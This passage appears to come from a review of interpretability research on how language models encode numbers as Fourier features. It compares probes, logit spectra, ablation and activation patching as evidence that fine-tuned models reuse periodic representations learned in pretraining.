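Given these results, discussions of "inherited Fourier features" should distinguish spectral peaks from readable residues. A model acquires the peaks almost automatically during pretraining, but it acquires readable residues only if it learns from the contexts in which numbers appear. The distinction may also matter for fine-tuning, because the model pretrained on random numbers had the peaks but learned to add more slowly than the one pretrained on normal text.

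However, a probe can score low even when the information is present. On the original text, the transformer's kappa was 85.4% for the last digit but 63.5% for the remainder on division by 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A kappa of 85.4% means that the probe identified 87% of last digits correctly, and converting its answers to remainders would give a kappa of at least 83%.

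The direct probe probably does worse because it has to group digits such as 3 and 8, which are on opposite sides of a period-10 circle. No straight line can separate that pair from the other digits. A probe can therefore miss information that a later, nonlinear layer could use.

### The pretrained models under the stricter test

The embeddings in the disputed experiments pass the test easily. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight published models, using all the numbers below 1,000 that have their own token. For GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL, there are 819 of these. The kappas for five of the models were:

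| Model | n mod 2 | n mod 5 | n mod 10 | n mod 3 | n mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4% | 98.5% | 99.9% | −3.5% | −9.4% |
| GPT-2-XL | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% | −10.4% | −12.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 34.3% | −7.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | −10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 84.4% |

Zhou and colleagues were therefore correct that GPT-2-XL inherited usable features, although inferring this from peaks was not safe. The probe result applies most directly to their experiment with GPT-2-small (listed here as GPT-2), in which they gave pretrained embeddings to an otherwise randomly initialized model. They froze those embeddings, so the residues were available throughout training. In GPT-2-XL, fine-tuning could change the embeddings, and there are no probe scores from after fine-tuning.

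The negative scores mean a probe did worse than guessing. This can happen when nearby numbers have similar vectors but different remainders, so a probe assigns a held-out number to its neighbour's class.

The scores for division by 3 show that some models have features beyond the decimal ones. Llama-3-8B's embeddings encode the remainder almost perfectly, although the generalized helix has no wave of period 3. A representation of numbers based only on periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 therefore leaves out something Llama has learned, though Llama may not use it for addition.

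Fu and colleagues also tested longer numbers, up to 999,999, which the models' tokenizers split into two or three tokens. They probed the vector at the last token in a middle layer. GPT-2-XL's kappa was 100.0% for the last digit and 99.0% for the remainder on division by 1,000, and Llama-3-8B's were 99.1% and 92.1%. The last token always contains the last digit, but a model may have to combine digits from two tokens to get the remainder, so the remainder is more informative. Fu and colleagues describe this as a harder test because the last token does not identify the whole number, but that reason does not apply to the last digit.

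### Reading the exact number from its embedding

A residue identifies only the class a number belongs to, while *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* tests whether a probe can recover the number itself. This is difficult to test because a model has only one embedding for 42. A probe trained on that embedding can memorize the answer, but without it the probe has no training example of 42.

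The researchers solve this by building the order of the numbers into the probe. They assign each integer a fixed list of sine and cosine values, and the probe learns to match embeddings to these lists. It can then recognise 42 from its place in the pattern, even if it trained only on other numbers. In testing, it must choose among all the numbers from 0 to 999.

This probe was nearly perfect on most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It did better than probes that treat the embedding as a position on a line or as a binary code. Its accuracy was zero with random vectors or with embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so its success depends on information in the embeddings.

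OLMo 2 32B is the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sine probe does poorly on them, but the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. Clean waves in the embeddings are evidently not necessary for accurate addition, at least in a model of this size. Later layers could build a more regular representation, as GPT-J's first layer seems to do.

The researchers also asked whether arithmetic errors involve numbers the probe misreads. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so the only misread input was 4. About 0.4% of all possible problems have 4 as an input, compared with 4.6% of the problems the model got wrong.

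The association disappeared in subtraction, where three of the misread numbers could appear. Those three numbers occur in about 0.6% of possible problems but only 0.4% of errors.

Adjusting the four embeddings until the probe read them correctly reduced errors on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This experiment is better evidence than the error counts because it changed the embeddings and measured the effect. But it covered four tokens in one model, and most of the errors remained.

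Štefánik and colleagues later compared the spectra of eight models and found that they all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. This agreement is weak evidence that the models have learned the same thing, because the familiar peaks can arise just from how often each number appears in text. The probe results are more convincing because, in most cases, sine probes recovered numbers from intermediate layers with more than 90% accuracy, even in ordinary sentences.

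They also found that probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on arithmetic prompts too, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary sentences. A probe trained only on arithmetic may therefore depend on features of the prompt as well as on the number.

### Peaks that come from the output matrix

Spectra of layer outputs have a further problem, which follows from how Zhou and colleagues define them. They multiply a layer's output x by the output matrix W_U to get logits, then apply the Fourier matrix F. Matrix products can be regrouped, so

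F·(W_U·x) = (F·W_U)·x.

The matrix F·W_U is the Fourier transform of the output matrix and does not depend on x. Let w(k) be its row for wave k. The strength of that wave in the logits is

w(k)·x = ‖w(k)‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ(k),

where θ(k) is the angle between w(k) and x. The length ‖w(k)‖ is the strength of wave k in the output embeddings themselves. Only the angle depends on the direction of the layer's output.

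For a random direction in D dimensions, cos² θ(k) averages 1/D for every wave. The average squared strength of wave k is then ‖w(k)‖²·‖x‖²/D, so the logit spectrum has the same shape as the spectrum of the output matrix. If the embeddings are five times as strong at period 10 as at neighbouring periods, the logits of a random vector are typically about five times as strong there too. A layer's output lacks the peak only if it is nearly perpendicular to w(k).

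This is why peaks in the layer outputs of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, and of GPT-2-small with pretrained embeddings, are weak evidence. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch had no peaks in its number embeddings, so one would not expect peaks in its logits either. Their absence from the logits therefore adds little independent evidence.

A fairer measure would divide each wave's strength by ‖w(k)‖, which leaves ‖x‖·cos θ(k). A peak that remained would mean the layer's output points towards that wave more than a random vector would.

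Reading a vector through the output matrix can also miss information the vector contains. Štefánik and colleagues compared their sine probe with the tuned lens, which adjusts an intermediate vector before applying the output matrix. From the last token of a long number, the sine probe recovered the preceding token with 99% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the tuned lens. Their probes also recovered accurate sums from earlier layers than the logit lens had. They take this as evidence against Zhou and colleagues' account, in which the layers gradually refine a rough answer.

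Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found a clearer case in Gemma4-12B-it, which writes its answers one digit at a time. In a late layer, they identified 22 directions that control the answer to sums and differences below 100. Nine determine the digit the model writes next, and the other 13 are perpendicular to everything the output matrix uses to distinguish digits.

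For pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, copying only the 13 hidden directions from one run to the other left the first digit the same, but in 77.6% of cases it changed the second digit to match the copied answer. A Fourier transform of the digit logits at that position would show none of this information.

### What each kind of evidence can show about reuse

Zhou and colleagues and Fu and colleagues have tested GPT-2-XL in different ways at different stages:

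| Evidence on single-token numbers | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on addition | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of number embeddings | Peaks at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 | The same peaks | No such peaks |
| Linear probes for residues | Kappa above 98% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Removing waves from layer outputs | Not reported | Large loss of accuracy | Not reported |
| Patching | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

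Spectra are the weakest evidence of reuse. Matching peaks before and after fine-tuning are compatible with reuse, but how often numbers appear in text can produce such peaks even in embeddings that a probe cannot read. Peaks in layer outputs add little evidence unless researchers first correct for the output matrix.

Probes can show that residues are available to later layers. A probe trained before fine-tuning and then frozen can also test whether a representation survived. But probes cannot show that the model uses what they detect.

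Fourier features can be poor controls for a model's answers even when its vectors have periodic structure, as Juan and colleagues found in Gemma. The 11 of Gemma's 22 controlling directions that best matched the Fourier features accounted for only 23% of the effect on the answer. The corresponding figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 84%. Steering with Fourier features made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance. The two models split numbers differently, which may partly explain the gap.

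Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses periodic features. If removing the high-frequency components causes errors in the last digit, as it did in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the network depended on them. But this doesn't show whether the network's layers inherited their method of addition from pretraining or learned it during fine-tuning. Ablating the same components before fine-tuning would be informative only if the pretrained model could already do some of the sums. A small drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because other components may compensate for those removed.

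Patching is the strongest of the four because it tests whether the model gives a particular predicted answer. Many kinds of damage can lower accuracy, but few would make a model answer 118 whenever the copied vector represents 118. The helix patches in GPT-J and the steering experiments in Llama-3.1-8B provide this kind of evidence that pretrained models use periodic features, though neither involves fine-tuning.

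To test reuse, researchers have to patch activations between a model's pretrained and fine-tuned versions at a point before the fine-tuned model combines the two numbers. If the pretrained layers can turn the fine-tuned model's vectors for 15 and 93 into 108, they already contain a working method for addition.
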